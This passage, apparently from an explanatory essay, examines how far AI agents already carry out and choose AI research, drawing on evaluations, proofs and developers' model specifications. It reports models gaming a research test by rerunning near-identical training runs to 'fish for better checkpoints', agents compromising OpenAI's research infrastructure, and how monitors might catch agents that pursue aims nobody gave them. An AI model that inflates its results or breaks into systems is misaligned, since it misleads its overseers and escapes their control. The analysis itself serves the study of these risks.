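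An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), gives some evidence of who decided what to work on, which neither company's main figure measures. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and high-level planning made up a minimal share. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. They also had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over six months.

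The division of labor is similar in ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

However, the share of decisions that people make depends on how one counts them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports Anthropic's view that people make only a single-digit percentage of "directional decisions". A researcher who asks for a small model that is good at coding has made one decision. The AI that carries out the request may make hundreds, about which data to use, which results to trust and when to stop. The researcher would then have made less than 1% of the decisions, even though that one decision set the aim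 for the rest.

People made such a request in practice when they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out Luna's post-training, the later stage of training that develops particular skills and shapes how a model behaves. The prompt was fairly underspecified, so Sol had to fill in a good deal for itself.

AI is probably already speeding up AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent several weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Globaia's summary, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, mainly by helping human researchers. The study had no control group. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that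 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. Still, an acceleration of this size is hard to reconcile with the plateau that Salib predicted.

### Having ideas and carrying them out

If AI were good at carrying out ideas but bad at choosing them, people could hand over nearly all of the research work and still control its direction. In the summer and autumn of 2026, researchers published two tests that involved both skills.

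*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to each invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip and no internet access. Epoch compared the models' results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

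*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) presents the human method. A model learning to write code by trial and error usually gets only a score for each attempt, but a failed program also produces an error message that may show what went wrong. The human method turns such messages into much more detailed feedback, and it needs no outside teacher because the model learns from its own mistakes.

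Neither AI came up with a method comparable to the human one. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved only 15%. This improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. If a worthless method's scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the baseline by about 1.5 points on average. The models' reasoning showed they understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

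A machine that wanted AI to improve would have little reason to do this, since a lucky score doesn't make the next model better. The behavior makes more sense in a system that has learned to get high scores, like the small models that Africa and Ting trained to grade themselves. But Owen and Bye weren't sure whether the models meant to cheat or were partly confused.

Epoch also tested newer models that had probably read about the human method during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by reconstructing part of it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several bad results. Neither fully solved the task. Even with a good idea, they had to get it working and recognise that their code might be causing the early failures.

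Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents broader questions that no single score could settle. They took the questions from two papers by other researchers that were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in tables has changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model, plus additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as if for a leading conference and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6.

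The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Their first hypotheses were also similar to the original authors', so they had little difficulty thinking of promising ideas, but they were much worse at judging them. In both runs the agent began with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the test failed.

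Weitzman's rule shows that starting with a long shot can be sensible, but only if the test is good enough to justify dropping the idea after a negative result. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right, and a small experiment would detect a right idea only 40% of the time. If the experiment finds nothing, the chance that the idea is right falls to about 20%. If an ambitious idea was worth trying at 30%, that small drop may well leave it worth testing again with a better experiment.

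The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, often for reasons that the human reviewers later gave too. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of their budget for the model unspent, although Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use it. We can't conclude much about motive from the unspent money. An agent with a strong wish to answer its question should have kept spending, but these agents also seemed to have little sense of how much time and money they had.

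The experiment covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents would fail at such work. But a second system using GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all of the failures on one of the questions.

AI is better at choosing ideas when each one can be scored quickly, as in AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. Fable 5 introduced real innovations, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made marginal changes. Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw no fundamentally new method in its own trials of autonomous research, but it found that models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results.

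Models' judgement is probably improving too. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the person's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. People may make worse choices than usual at difficult points, so this doesn't show that Claude would do as well throughout a project.

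OpenAI's researchers gave a similar account in interviews for the November report. They complained about the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for training GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

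If people lose that advantage, companies will have good reason to let AI choose its own research projects. The companies would still set the broad aim of building better models. But many projects might serve that aim about equally well, and a preference for hard problems, like the one Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview, could then determine which ones the AI pursued.

### Who chose what in two famous proofs

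Mathematicians have long known which problems they most want to solve, so people usually choose the problem before any AI is involved. It can be much harder to find out who chose the approach.

Alpöge chose to work on the Riemann hypothesis and guided the approach at first. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude therefore seems to have made more of the decisions as the proof came together, though these were decisions about how to prove a statement that Bernhard Riemann had written down 167 years earlier.

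The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that these equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science, in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Again, people had already identified the problem as important, since it was one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000.

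The origin of the approach is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the main idea and the agents worked it out. If OpenAI is right, the agents may have found the idea themselves, or OpenAI's staff may have suggested it. The proof is correct in either case, but we can't determine from it where the idea came from.

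A search by 10,000 agents also involves deciding which approaches deserve more effort. Even if someone else chose the goal, an AI that makes those decisions is ranking research projects, as a superintelligent inventor would have to. To learn how the AI ranks them, we would need the records of the search, including the approaches it abandoned.

### What developers tell their models to want

Staff and users give a model its tasks, but developers also write down how it should behave in general and train it accordingly. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

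In a 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI allowed the model to pursue only goals that followed from its instructions and the document itself. It told the model not to adopt any other goals as ends in themselves, such as self-preservation, evading shutdown, or accumulating computing power, data or other resources.

This rule forbids new final goals, but Omohundro's argument is about instrumental ones. A model that gathered extra computing power only to finish its assigned research sooner would not be treating that power as an end in itself. OpenAI would need other rules to prevent this, such as limits on what the model may do without permission.

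In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The model should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets and under human oversight, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what people value. OpenAI's reason for the change was that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. AI research often puts a model in this position. A prompt as loose as the one for Luna leaves many choices open, and a model faithful to human intent would try to make them as the researchers would want, even if it would prefer a different kind of successor.

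Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude is more explicit about successors. It says Claude should not seek power in unauthorised ways, or influence the training or values of any AI model, including itself, in ways that the people it works for have forbidden or would forbid if asked. When Claude helps to develop AI, it should shape models only in directions that fit its instructions and the intentions behind them, and not towards its own views about what training should aim for or towards preserving its own traits. When asked to evaluate its successors, it should show them no special leniency.

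These rules forbid an AI from passing on its own values, as Salib's paperclip AI would most want to do with its desire to bend metal. They also forbid secretly holding back a successor for fear of what it might value. If Claude follows them, we expect it to help build models that differ from it whenever Anthropic asks, even if it doesn't know how to align those models with its own values.

Anthropic hopes that Claude will be curious and care about helping to solve important problems, such as disease. By the usual argument, an AI that cares about curing diseases has reason to invent and to become more capable. The constitution leaves those reasons in place but restricts how Claude may act on them.

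Documents like these are good evidence of what developers intend, but weaker evidence of what their models want. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down a service it used for training. The incident shows that agents can do things their developers don't want, but not that these agents wanted to improve themselves, since breaking into a system can also be a shortcut to finishing an assigned task.

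### How a wish to improve would show

A company can keep producing better models even if none of its AI systems wants to improve. The company wants a better model, its researchers divide the work into tasks, and AI agents finish enough of them to speed up development.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows how strong this human demand is. After early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted the model to research environments with higher security. In the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, while the amount going to other models rose by 17%, making up for about 85% of the drop. By OpenAI's account, researchers were finding other uses for the computing power, which would explain the shift even if the models did not care which of them was training.

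If an AI wanted to improve itself, observers probably couldn't tell from its normal work. An AI that wants a better successor will work hard when asked to build one, but so will an AI that only follows instructions. The two should behave differently when the work has nothing to do with AI, or when someone asks them to stop.

Suppose a company assigns AI agents to repair its billing system, and they use part of their computing budget to improve the code that trains the next model. A single case could be a mistake, but if they did it repeatedly under differently worded prompts, with no reward for it, and even when it delayed the repairs, the best explanation would be that they wanted the training code to be better. To test whether they wanted this only to help finish the repairs, researchers could vary how much a better next model would help with them.

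Researchers could look for a model's preferences about successors in a similar way. They could give it two equally difficult tasks, training a successor that shares its traits and training one that doesn't. If the dissimilar successor was consistently worse, and the model made errors in training it that it didn't make elsewhere, this would suggest that its instructions weren't the only thing guiding its work.

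AI companies already have much of the data they would need to check whether their agents do useful work on AI that nobody requested. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, and its monitoring software had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. But monitors that look for dangerous actions could easily miss an agent that was quietly making harmless improvements to the training code, so someone would have to search specifically for that kind of work.

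A pause in training would be a particularly good time to check whether an AI agent is acting on an aim that nobody gave it. When OpenAI halted some of its training in July, its researchers had obvious reasons to want to restart it, but an agent working on something unrelated had no instructions to do so. If that agent had repeatedly neglected its own task to find a way to restart the training, it would have been acting on such an aim.
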